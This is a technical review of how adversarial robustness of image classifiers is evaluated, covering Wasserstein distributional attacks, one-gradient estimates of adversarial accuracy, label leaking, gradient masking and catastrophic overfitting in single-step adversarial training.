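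Their other theorem shows that for any ε above zero, there are a data set and two classifiers such that the first makes no errors under attack and the second is almost always wrong, yet the first has the higher worst-case loss. For a simple example with ten labels, suppose one classifier gives the true label a probability of 11% on every input and each of the other nine labels about 9.9%. It is always right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another classifier gives the true label 45% and one other label 55%, so it is always wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.80. Neither classifier's output depends on the input, so no perturbation changes these numbers.

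Le and colleagues show that the theorem covers cross-entropy, DLR and the hinge loss, among others. ReDLR meets the same condition. It is zero on every error and can be arbitrarily close to zero on correct outputs, so many narrowly correct decisions can look worse than a mixture of confident correct decisions and errors.

These theorems allow classifiers to assign any scores to any inputs, so they don't show how often ranking real networks by loss reverses their ranking by accuracy. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set and pointed to one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy. They found more reversals on single images, but they had selected those images to show reversals. Evaluators normally count errors after the attack instead of comparing losses, which avoids part of the problem. But an attack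 guided by the loss may still use a shared budget where the loss rises most, when the same amount elsewhere would have caused more errors.

### Choosing which images to attack

To count errors directly, an attacker only needs to know how far each correctly classified image is from the nearest error. With p = 2, getting an image at distance D misclassified uses D² of a total budget of Nε². The attacker does best by taking the images in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out.

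Suppose four images lie at distances 0.5ε, ε, 1.5ε and 3ε from their nearest errors. A pointwise attacker breaks the first two and leaves 50% accuracy. An attacker with a shared budget of 4ε² can break the first three, which uses 0.25ε² + ε² + 2.25ε² = 3.5ε². The fourth needs 9ε², and only 0.5ε² is left. The Wasserstein distance allows the attacker to move part of an image's weight, so 1/18 of the fourth image's weight can move to the error while the rest stays in place. This is like perturbing the image one time in eighteen. Accuracy falls to 23.6%.

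W-PGD instead spreads the budget over every correctly classified image with a nonzero gradient, including those it will never cause the model to misclassify, and it moves the images with the steepest loss furthest. Once an image is misclassified, the attack takes no more steps on it, but the part of its perturbation beyond the decision boundary still counts against the budget. Each rescaling can also pull a misclassified image back across the boundary, and if this happens after the last step, the attack cannot correct it.

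Le and colleagues' attack, WDA, first collects candidate points for each image using any choice of attacks. It then solves a linear program to divide each image's weight among its candidates, maximizing the error rate within the shared budget. The result is still an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because the nearest error may not be among the candidates.

Splitting weights can hardly affect the accuracy, although the paper describes it as a main difference from earlier attacks. The paper notes that the optimal solution uses at most N + 1 points for N images. Every image needs at least one point, so at most one image is split. On a test set of 10,000 images, that split can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Any larger gain must come from better candidates and from choosing which images to attack.

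They also propose a new search for nearby errors, which is itself a first-order attack:

- Choose the rival labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet.
- For each rival, take up to 16 steepest ascent steps of length ε/4 on the difference between the rival's score and the true label's score.
- When a step causes an error, halve the segment between the last correct point and the error eight times to find an error closer to the boundary.
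- Keep the closest error found for any rival.

This takes at most 48 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 160 on ImageNet. Giving each rival label its own path avoids the problem that FGSM had with three labels. The steps are not projected and can reach 4ε, because when images share a budget, an error beyond ε may still be worth the budget it uses.

The table gives average accuracies for p = 2 and r = ∞, with ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR data sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The column for W-PGD alone averages the results that Le and colleagues list for individual networks.

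| Data set | Networks | W-PGD alone | W-PGD points in WDA | New search in WDA | Minutes, W-PGD | Minutes, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45.6% | 33.6% | 29.5% | 49 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 23.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% | 44 | 22 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% | 73 | 48 |

WDA lowers the estimate by 9 to 12 points with candidates from W-PGD, and by another 4 to 7 points with the new search. The time comparison is less certain because, for WDA, Le and colleagues ran W-PGD at both ε and 4ε and don't report separate times for the two runs. The original attack alone may therefore be faster than the table shows.

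Most of the improvement comes from dividing the budget well. When WDA divides the budget among its points, Auto-PGD, a pointwise version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, leaves 40.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a better result than W-PGD gets on its own. Adding the halving step to the other attacks also lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points for p = 1 and p = 2, because errors closer to the boundary use less of the budget.

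Bai and colleagues reported 46.6% adversarial accuracy for a ResNet-18 under W-PGD with ReDLR, and Le and colleagues got 46.7% when they repeated the attack. The new search with WDA lowered the accuracy to 25.2%, so the earlier figure was reproducible but too high by at least 21 points. Across the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the difference between the two attacks ranges from 12 to 25 points, which is enough to change the networks' order. The network that ranks fourth under W-PGD ranks second under the new attack.

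The new search has no such advantage under the pointwise threat model. On the same ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy to 58.5% in 4 minutes, while AutoAttack reduced it to 55.5% in 104 minutes.

### Fine-tuning against the shared budget

In their 2025 paper on training, Bai and colleagues tested whether networks that resist pointwise attacks can learn to resist distributional ones. They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with p = 2, r = ∞ and ε = 8/255. Their method replaces the pointwise attack in TRADES with a 20-step W-PGD attack.

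The training method uses ReDLR to guide the attack and cross-entropy to train the weights. ReDLR can't train the weights because it is flat on misclassified images, so it provides no gradient for correcting them.

The shared budget is also hard to use when training in batches, because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes after every update of the weights. Their solution is to estimate Υ from a random 10% of the images and give each batch the budget εΥ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the value for that batch. If the weights stayed fixed and Υ were exact, batches of equal size would together use the full budget. The full W-PGD attack did more damage than a pointwise attack, and the batch version achieved only about half of that extra damage on two of the networks, but more than 90% of it on two others.

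The table shows each network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with the best of eight settings.

| Pre-training data | No attack | Pointwise PGD | W-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| With external images | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
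| With 20 million synthetic images (network A) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (network B) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under W-PGD rose for all five networks. Only the two trained on CIFAR-10 alone maintained their pointwise robustness, although the abstract says that the method maintains it. The other three lost 1.4 to 3.1 points, which Bai and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning on the small original data set after pre-training on far more images. All five networks lost accuracy on clean images.

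The gains of 1 to 10 points are smaller than the amount by which W-PGD overestimates adversarial accuracy. Before fine-tuning, network B had an adversarial accuracy of 52.1% under W-PGD but 34.7% under Le and colleagues' attack. The fine-tuned networks were also both trained and tested on W-PGD examples, so part of their gain may be resistance to that particular way of dividing the budget. Running WDA on them would show whether it is.

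## Estimating adversarial accuracy from one gradient

A 50-step W-PGD attack can take up to 12 hours per network, most of it spent recomputing gradients. Bai and colleagues also propose a much faster method that uses one gradient per image to estimate upper and lower bounds on adversarial accuracy. It works for shared budgets as well as the usual pointwise ones.

Both estimates are for the ratio

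R(ε) = A(ε) / A(0),

where A(0) is the clean accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that no attack within the budget causes new errors. Clean accuracy takes a single pass over the test set to measure, so an estimate of R(ε) immediately gives one of A(ε).

### The two estimates

The upper estimate is accuracy after the one-step attack divided by clean accuracy. With separate budgets in the maximum norm, that attack is FGSM. If FGSM lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the upper estimate is 0.9. Like the result of any attack, this estimate is a true upper bound at any budget.

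The lower estimate comes from the loss. An attack that causes many new errors should also raise the average loss by a lot, so a limit on the loss limits the number of errors. Let C be the mean loss on the images that the network classifies correctly before any attack, and W the mean loss on those it misclassifies. The average loss over the whole test set is

V(0) = A(0)·C + (1 − A(0))·W.

Now take the attack that lowers accuracy to A(ε). Suppose that after it, the correctly classified images have a mean loss of at least C and the misclassified ones a mean loss of at least W. The highest average loss within the budget, V(ε), can't be lower than the average loss under this particular attack, so

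V(ε) ≥ A(ε)·C + (1 − A(ε))·W.

Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives

A(ε) ≥ A(0) − (V(ε) − V(0)) / (W − C).

Each new error therefore requires the loss to rise by W − C, so the total rise limits how many errors the attacker can cause. Dividing by A(0) gives the paper's form, R(ε) ≥ (W − V(ε)) / (W − V(0)).

Computing V(ε) is infeasible for a large network, so Bai and colleagues use the sensitivity theorem's first-order prediction, V(0) + εΥ. When each image has its own perturbation budget, measured in the maximum norm, Υ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, averaged over all images.

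Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 0.90 and a mean loss of 0.3 on correctly classified images and 2.0 on misclassified ones. An attack with ε = 2/255 is predicted to raise the loss by 0.2 (Υ = 25.5). The overall loss is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.47, so the predicted loss under attack is 0.67. To first order, the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy is then at least (2.0 − 0.67)/(2.0 − 0.47) = 1.33/1.53 = 0.869, so adversarial accuracy is at least about 0.78.

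The method also measures the average loss after the one-step attack and uses whichever value is higher, since a higher loss gives a more cautious estimate. If the measured loss in the example were 0.72, the ratio would fall to 0.837 and the estimate of adversarial accuracy to 0.75. Measuring this loss takes no extra computation, because the upper estimate already requires running the network on the perturbed images.

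### Errors that cost less than the formula charges

The derivation assumes that misclassified images still have a mean loss of at least W after the attack. This is doubtful, because an image that has just crossed the decision boundary usually has a much lower loss than one the network got wrong from the start. With two labels, cross-entropy at the boundary is log 2, or 0.69, whereas W in the example is 2.0. An image already close to the boundary needs only a tiny rise in loss to become an error, but the formula assumes a rise of 1.7.

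The following 100 images have the same clean accuracy and mean losses as the example. Suppose there are two labels and the worst-case attack raises every image's loss by 0.2.

| Images | Loss before | Loss after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.35 | right | right |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | right | wrong |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.20 | wrong | wrong |

The average loss rises from 0.47 to 0.67, as before, so the lower estimate is still 0.78, but adversarial accuracy is only 0.60. The 40 misclassified images now have a mean loss of 1.15, well below the 2.0 that the derivation requires.

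If FGSM finds these errors, the upper estimate of adversarial accuracy is 0.60, which shows that the lower estimate of 0.78 is wrong. The failure is harder to notice when FGSM misses many of the errors, because the lower estimate can then exceed the true value while staying below the upper estimate.

Bai and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They describe the assumption as requiring well-separated classes, so that an attack within a small enough budget can rarely succeed. Their formal condition is much stronger. It requires that, under every allowed attack, the correctly classified images and the misclassified images, each taken as a group, move by a Wasserstein distance that is negligible compared with ε. Shifting every correctly classified image by ε/2 in the same direction would usually violate this condition, even if it caused no errors.

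If the formal condition held, the mean losses of the two groups could not change to first order. The whole first-order rise in the loss would then come from new errors, and the lower estimate would be exact to first order rather than just a bound. In practice, the loss also rises on images that stay correct and on images that were already wrong. The formula treats those rises as if they came from new errors, which lowers the estimate. This probably offsets some of the formula's undercounting of new errors among images near the boundary, but it is not guaranteed to offset all of it.

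The further assumption that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 under every allowed attack is much less of a problem. It ensures that both groups contain images, so their mean losses exist.

### An asymptotic bound is not a certificate

The lower estimate holds up to an error o(ε), but the theorem gives no budget below which that error is guaranteed to be smaller than a given value. The estimate therefore can't certify accuracy at a specific budget such as ε = 4/255, because it can be wrong there even though the theorem is correct.

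For a finite test set, the first-order statement is also nearly uninformative. Let D be the smallest distance from any correctly classified image to its nearest error. D is above zero if the network's scores are continuous and each of these images has a single highest score. When every image has its own budget and ε is below D, no attack succeeds and R(ε) is 1. With a shared budget and p = 2, moving a share w of the images across the boundary uses at least wD² of the available ε², so accuracy falls by at most ε²/D². In both cases accuracy does not fall to first order in ε, so any estimate that starts at 1 and declines with ε satisfies the statement.

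If the losses of the 100 images rise in proportion to the budget, a quarter of the budget raises each loss by 0.05 and causes no new errors. Adversarial accuracy is then 0.90, and the lower estimate, 0.87, is correct. The estimate fails at about 47% of the budget, when all 30 images near the boundary cross it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real test set has such a cluster of images.

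Bai and colleagues called their results "certified bounds" in a preprint and "asymptotically certified" in the published version. Neither term means certified accuracy, and the published version acknowledges that the theory only covers budgets for which the linear approximation works.

They also derive a guarantee for accuracy on new images, but it is useless for ordinary photographs. The guarantee depends on the distance between a sample of images and the distribution it was drawn from, and the bound on that distance hardly falls as the sample grows.

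### Seconds instead of minutes

The reason to use this method is its speed. Bai and colleagues compared the time needed to compute both estimates with the time needed to run AutoAttack, using batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, and averaged the times over the RobustBench networks of each architecture. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, and the numbers after the abbreviation give the network's depth and width.

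| Architecture | AutoAttack | Both estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 175 s | 0.49 s | 357 times |
| PreActResNet-18 | 197 s | 0.52 s | 379 times |
| ResNet-50 | 271 s | 0.17 s | 1,594 times |
| WRN-28-10 | 401 s | 0.55 s | 729 times |
| WRN-34-10 | 456 s | 0.53 s | 860 times |
| WRN-70-16 | 2,369 s | 1.46 s | 1,623 times |

For the full test set of 10,000 images, the WRN-70-16 times come to about two and a half minutes and 66 hours. The shorter times are less reliable. The estimates took only a third as long on ResNet-50 as on ResNet-18, even though ResNet-50 is deeper, so fixed overheads or differences between runs probably account for much of the half second.

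The comparison with AutoAttack also makes the method look faster than a comparison with PGD would, because AutoAttack does far more computation than a single PGD run. The estimates are about 50 times as fast as 50-step PGD, as expected from the number of gradients. The timings are for a budget of 8/255, at which some of the lower estimates are wrong.

### The fit at small budgets

To check the estimates, Bai and colleagues compared them with the accuracy ratio under 50-step PGD, which they ran with both cross-entropy and DLR. The table summarizes their CIFAR-10 results for separate budgets, in percentage points of the ratio. The averages are calculated from the listed networks.

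| Norm | ε | Networks | Upper estimate above PGD by | Lower estimate below PGD by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2/255 | 61 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.9) | 1.8 (0.7 to 3.5) |
| Maximum | 4/255 | 61 | 2.3 (1.2 to 4.3) | 3.1 (0.9 to 6.1) |
| Euclidean | 1/8 | 19 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) |
| Euclidean | 1/4 | 19 | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.2) | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

The two estimates come from only one gradient per image, yet the PGD value lies between them for every network in the table. In the maximum norm, doubling the budget roughly doubles the average distance between the estimates, from 2.6 to 5.5 points.

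That precision is enough to separate a strong network from a weak one, but often not to rank similar networks. The PGD ratios of all 61 networks at 4/255 fall between 0.81 and 0.91, so an interval 5.5 points wide covers more than half of the range. One network had 74.2% accuracy under PGD and 75.9% under the one-step attack, while another had 72.6% and 76.3%. The second network ranks higher on one-step accuracy alone, but in this case the lower estimates, about 71% and 67%, give the correct order.

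PGD accuracy is only an upper bound, so a lower estimate below it may still be above adversarial accuracy. For the network with the smallest gap at 2/255, an attack that caused errors on another 0.6% of the test images would show that the lower estimate is too high. Bai and colleagues also excluded a network from the maximum-norm comparison because PGD and AutoAttack gave very different accuracies on it. This was reasonable, since they had no reliable reference value for that network, but the comparison therefore provides little evidence about networks with misleading gradients.

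The estimates are much further apart when images share a budget. With p = 2 and the maximum norm within each image, the lower estimate was 1.3 to 13.1 points below the ratio under 50-step W-PGD at ε = 1/510, and 1.9 to 19.9 points below it at ε = 1/255. Bai and colleagues used ReDLR here, which makes W zero and reduces the lower estimate to V(ε)/V(0).

The lower estimate may not account for all of this gap, because W-PGD can miss errors. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and used a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner to find a small perturbation that caused an error on each. They then set the shared budget to the root mean square of the perturbation sizes. The adversarial accuracy at that budget is zero, since these perturbations fit within it. W-PGD with 50 steps still left 66 of the 1,000 images correctly classified.

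Bai and colleagues report the same pattern for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The fit is close for separate budgets, but it varies from network to network for shared budgets.

### The failure at 8/255

At ε = 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the lower estimate exceeded the AutoAttack ratio for some networks. AutoAttack gives an upper bound on the true ratio, so those lower estimates are too high.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the curvature of the loss. The first-order prediction is a straight line in ε, but for cross-entropy the worst-case loss curves upward, so the line underestimates it. With two labels and a margin of 3, for example, the loss is 0.049 and its slope is 0.047 per unit of margin. The linear approximation predicts that lowering the margin to 1 raises the loss by 0.095. The actual rise is 0.265, because the slope gets steeper as the margin shrinks. The error bound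 βε² grows by a factor of 16 when ε goes from 2/255 to 8/255.

A modest error in the predicted loss changes the estimate of adversarial accuracy substantially. In the running example, the predicted rise in loss at 8/255 is four times 0.2, or 0.8, which puts adversarial accuracy at 0.43 or more. If the true rise were 1.0, the same formula would give a lower bound of 0.31. Each 0.1 by which the prediction underestimates the rise adds about 6 percentage points to the estimate.

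Using the actual loss after FGSM corrects for some of this curvature, but FGSM can miss the worst case, as it did on the two-pixel loss. When a weak attack makes the loss too low, the upper and lower estimates of adversarial accuracy are both too high.

### Five or fifty steps

A multistep attack gives a better value for V(ε). The evaluator runs n steps of the attack, measures the average loss at the end, and puts it into the same formula in place of the prediction. This takes about n times as much compute as the one-step estimate.

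More steps can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how the loss curves. With cross-entropy and separate budgets, more steps usually reach a higher loss than the straight line predicts, so the lower estimate of adversarial accuracy falls. In the running example, if five steps reached a loss of 0.75 instead of the predicted 0.67, the lower estimate would drop from 0.78 to 0.74.

With ReDLR and a shared budget, the worst-case loss curves downward instead. ReDLR is zero for every misclassified image, so an image adds nothing more to the loss after it crosses the boundary, while the straight line keeps rising. The one-step estimate is therefore too low, and extra steps raise it. Bai and colleagues found this upward shift when they plotted the 5-step and 50-step versions for shared budgets on CIFAR-10. Five steps also markedly improved the lower estimate on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

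Their rule of thumb is to compare the one-step and five-step versions. If the two are close, the linear approximation is working. If the two differ a lot, the evaluator should use the five-step version and perhaps check it against ten steps. The rule is sensible, but they plotted the multistep versions only for shared budgets, so they did not show that extra steps fix the pointwise failure at 8/255.

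More steps also correct only the error in the loss. In the table of 100 images, the loss of 0.67 was exact, but the lower estimate was still 18 points too high because so many images were near the boundary, and fifty steps would give the same estimate. The rule also fails under gradient masking, where a network's gradients do not lead to errors that exist within the budget. If the gradients are zero at every image, the predicted rise is zero and the steps do not change the images. The upper estimate, the one-step lower estimate and the five-step version then all equal 1, but their agreement is not evidence of the model's adversarial accuracy.

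Taking fifty steps also removes most of the method's advantage, because the evaluator has then run a full PGD attack, and counting the errors gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. The formula adds a rough idea of how much lower the true value might be.

### Other fast estimates

An upper bound on the worst-case loss that holds at every budget would remove the error from the linear approximation. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) work toward such a bound for shared budgets in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that existing bounds are often loose or require too much computation, and they tighten them by replacing a global Lipschitz constant with an exact Lipschitz certificate. Even an exact worst-case loss would still have to be converted into a number of classification errors.

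Estimating a distance for each image avoids that conversion. *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassified inputs, describes RR-Fast, which takes the sign of the gradient as a fixed direction and computes how quickly the scores change along it. From these rates it calculates a distance for each rival label and keeps the smallest as the image's robust radius. The share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose radius exceeds ε could also serve as an estimate of adversarial accuracy. This estimate would count images near the boundary individually, but it could be too high or too low because it relies on a linear approximation along a single direction.

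The slower version in *RAT*, RR-BS, runs FGSM with a growing budget until the predicted label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval to find the smallest budget that changes it. Each radius it finds comes with a perturbation that changes the label, so the true distance can't be larger.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) speeds up attacks on language models by predicting gradients. In its baseline results, FGSM succeeded on 6% of inputs for Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B and on 22% for Qwen2.5-3B, with margins of error of roughly 6 to 12 points, which suggests that a single step may reveal little about adversarial accuracy. Predicting the gradient makes an upper bound on that accuracy faster to compute but does not tighten it.

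Evaluators still mostly use many-step attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares methods designed to make adversarial training efficient and includes training time and memory in each method's score, but it measures robustness with 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which studies ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, evaluates AutoAttack at budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 queries.

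## Models that withstand one step and fail against many

On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, FGSM overstated adversarial accuracy by at least 10 points. On a network trained on FGSM examples, the error can exceed 80 points. Training on single-step examples is attractive because each weight update takes only two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven for a ten-step attack. But this training favours any change that makes FGSM fail, including changes that don't make the network robust.

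### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues encountered the problem in 2016, when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples in half of each batch. The table shows each network's accuracy against the attack used in its training.

| Attack in training and testing | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
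| One step toward the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network scored 88.7% on attacked images, 12.1 points higher than on clean ones. The attack must therefore have corrected the network's predictions on at least 6,050 of the 50,000 validation images. The 88.7% figure is useless as an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because clean accuracy is already a tighter one. Clean accuracy is an upper bound because the allowed set includes the clean image.

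Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and its perturbation is simple and predictable enough for a network to recognize. When there are only two labels, their loss gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the true label determines which way FGSM moves each pixel.

A network with one pixel is enough to show how this can raise accuracy. Let u be the pixel's change as a share of the budget, from −1 to 1, and let the score be

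a − 3u + 10 · max(0, u − 0.5) − 10 · max(0, −u − 0.5).

The model predicts label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative, and a is the score of the clean image. The last two terms are ReLU units that are off at the clean image, so they don't affect the gradient there. If the true label is A, FGSM moves u to 1 to lower the score. The linear approximation gives a − 3, but the first ReLU unit switches on and the score becomes a + 2. If the true label is B, FGSM moves u to −1 and the score becomes a − 2. In both cases the attack moves the score toward the true label, so an image of class A with a = −1 is misclassified when clean but classified correctly under FGSM.

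The same units make the network easy to fool. These are the scores for an image of class A with a = 1.

| u | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |

Half of the FGSM step causes an error. A full step in the opposite direction, which imitates the perturbation for label B, also causes one. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the error at 0.5 on its second step.

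Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a version of FGSM that uses the predicted label instead of the true one. The two versions produce the same perturbation whenever the prediction is right. Yet after 90,000 training steps, this network had only 40.9% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 8. The network trained with true labels had 85.3%, and one without adversarial training had 37.9%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore seems to have depended on the true label.

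They recommend evaluating with single-step attacks that don't use the true label. This stops the leak, but the estimated accuracy can still be far too high. A network trained on single steps toward the least likely label kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 against the same kind of step. The basic iterative method reduced its accuracy to 23.2%, slightly below the 25.9% of an undefended network, and repeated steps toward the least likely label reduced it to 1.5%.

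### Gradient masking and the random step

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) attributes this gap to the two ways single-step training can reach a low training loss. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can become so curved near the training images that one step along the gradient ends at a harmless point. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. It also undermines the rest of training, because the single-step attack stops producing useful adversarial examples to train on (*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, 2020).

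Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with the one adversarially trained on steps toward the least likely label. A single step reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the single-step and multistep perturbations was also lower, at 0.02 on the adversarially trained network compared with 0.13 on the ordinary one. Checking for tiny gradients would not have revealed the masking, because the adversarially trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

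At ε = 16/256, the trained network kept 73.4% accuracy against a single step along its own gradient, but only 64% to 65% against single steps computed on four other networks. An attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't, so this reversal is a strong sign that the network's gradients are misleading.

The masking was strongest close to the original image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, computed the gradient at the new point and used the other half of the budget for a sign step. This attack still computes only one gradient. The table compares this attack, an ordinary single step and two steps on 10,000 ImageNet images. The accuracies are converted from the reported error rates.

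| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step lowers the estimate of adversarial accuracy by 38 points. The attack with this step gives a lower estimate than the attack that computes two gradients, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the image.

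Random starts also help in the one-pixel example. On the image with a = 1, an attack that starts at a uniformly random point between −1 and 1 and takes one full step finds an error in 29% of runs. The probability that ten runs all miss is about 3%.

A random step is a less reliable test once the network has trained against it. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their own randomized attack. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

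"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proposed computing some of the adversarial examples used in training on other networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't distort. This reduced gradient masking and made the network's gradients more informative. On Inception v3, a single step now reached up to 18% of the iterative attack's loss. But accuracy under iterative attacks on the network itself hardly changed.

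### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training does not always produce a model that fails against many steps. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
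| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

The networks with no robustness have normal clean accuracy. During training, their accuracy under PGD fell from a reasonable level to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too, because the network has overfitted to the one-step attack used in training.

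An FGSM-trained network that avoids this collapse can be robust. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks from random starts and used an exact solver to measure their robustness at ε = 0.1. The solver verified 96.8% of the test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. So we can't tell whether a network is robust just from how it was trained.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked both accuracies as a CIFAR-10 network collapsed, again at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Until then, FGSM had been a good guide to robustness, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

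The problem also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a different single-step attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it at larger budgets even when they trained on two-step PGD examples.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the failure to a sudden change in how the gradient varies around each image. They measure this with gradient alignment,

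the average of cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ),

where η is a random point of the maximum-norm box and the average runs over images and random points. The cosine of two gradients is their inner product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. This makes FGSM ineffective, because it chooses its step from the gradient at the image and relies on the slope of the loss staying similar along that step. If later gradients are nearly at right angles to the first, the loss can rise or fall along the step, and its total rise may be unrelated to the predicted ε‖g‖₁. In the one-pixel example, the gradient keeps its direction when |u| is below 0.5 and reverses above it, so the alignment is exactly 0.

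If the alignment is 1 at every point of the box, one FGSM step finds the maximum, even if the gradient's length varies. The smoothness bound gives a similar result when β is small, but alignment is much easier to estimate because it takes only two gradients per image. Since alignment is an average over random points, it can be high even if the gradient changes direction in a small region on FGSM's path.

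Networks start out with high alignment, which explains why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters and traced it to one filter, which had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Random changes to the image therefore switched on many of its ReLU units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

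Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. However, training took three times as long as with FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by adding variety, since FGSM from the clean image produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples that they had moved to corners. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, versus 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so lack of variety was not the problem.

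They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, the typical perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. When both runs used early stopping, training with plain FGSM steps of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, and training with random starts gave 45.6%. Random starts also only postponed the collapse, raising the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, with accuracy at zero by 10/255.

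*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi et al., 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which shows that perturbation length can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full sign step computed at the noisy image, and does not clip the result back to the box around the original. If the signs were independent of the noise, the typical perturbation would be about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. N-FGSM still avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), although a few settings needed more noise or a shorter step.

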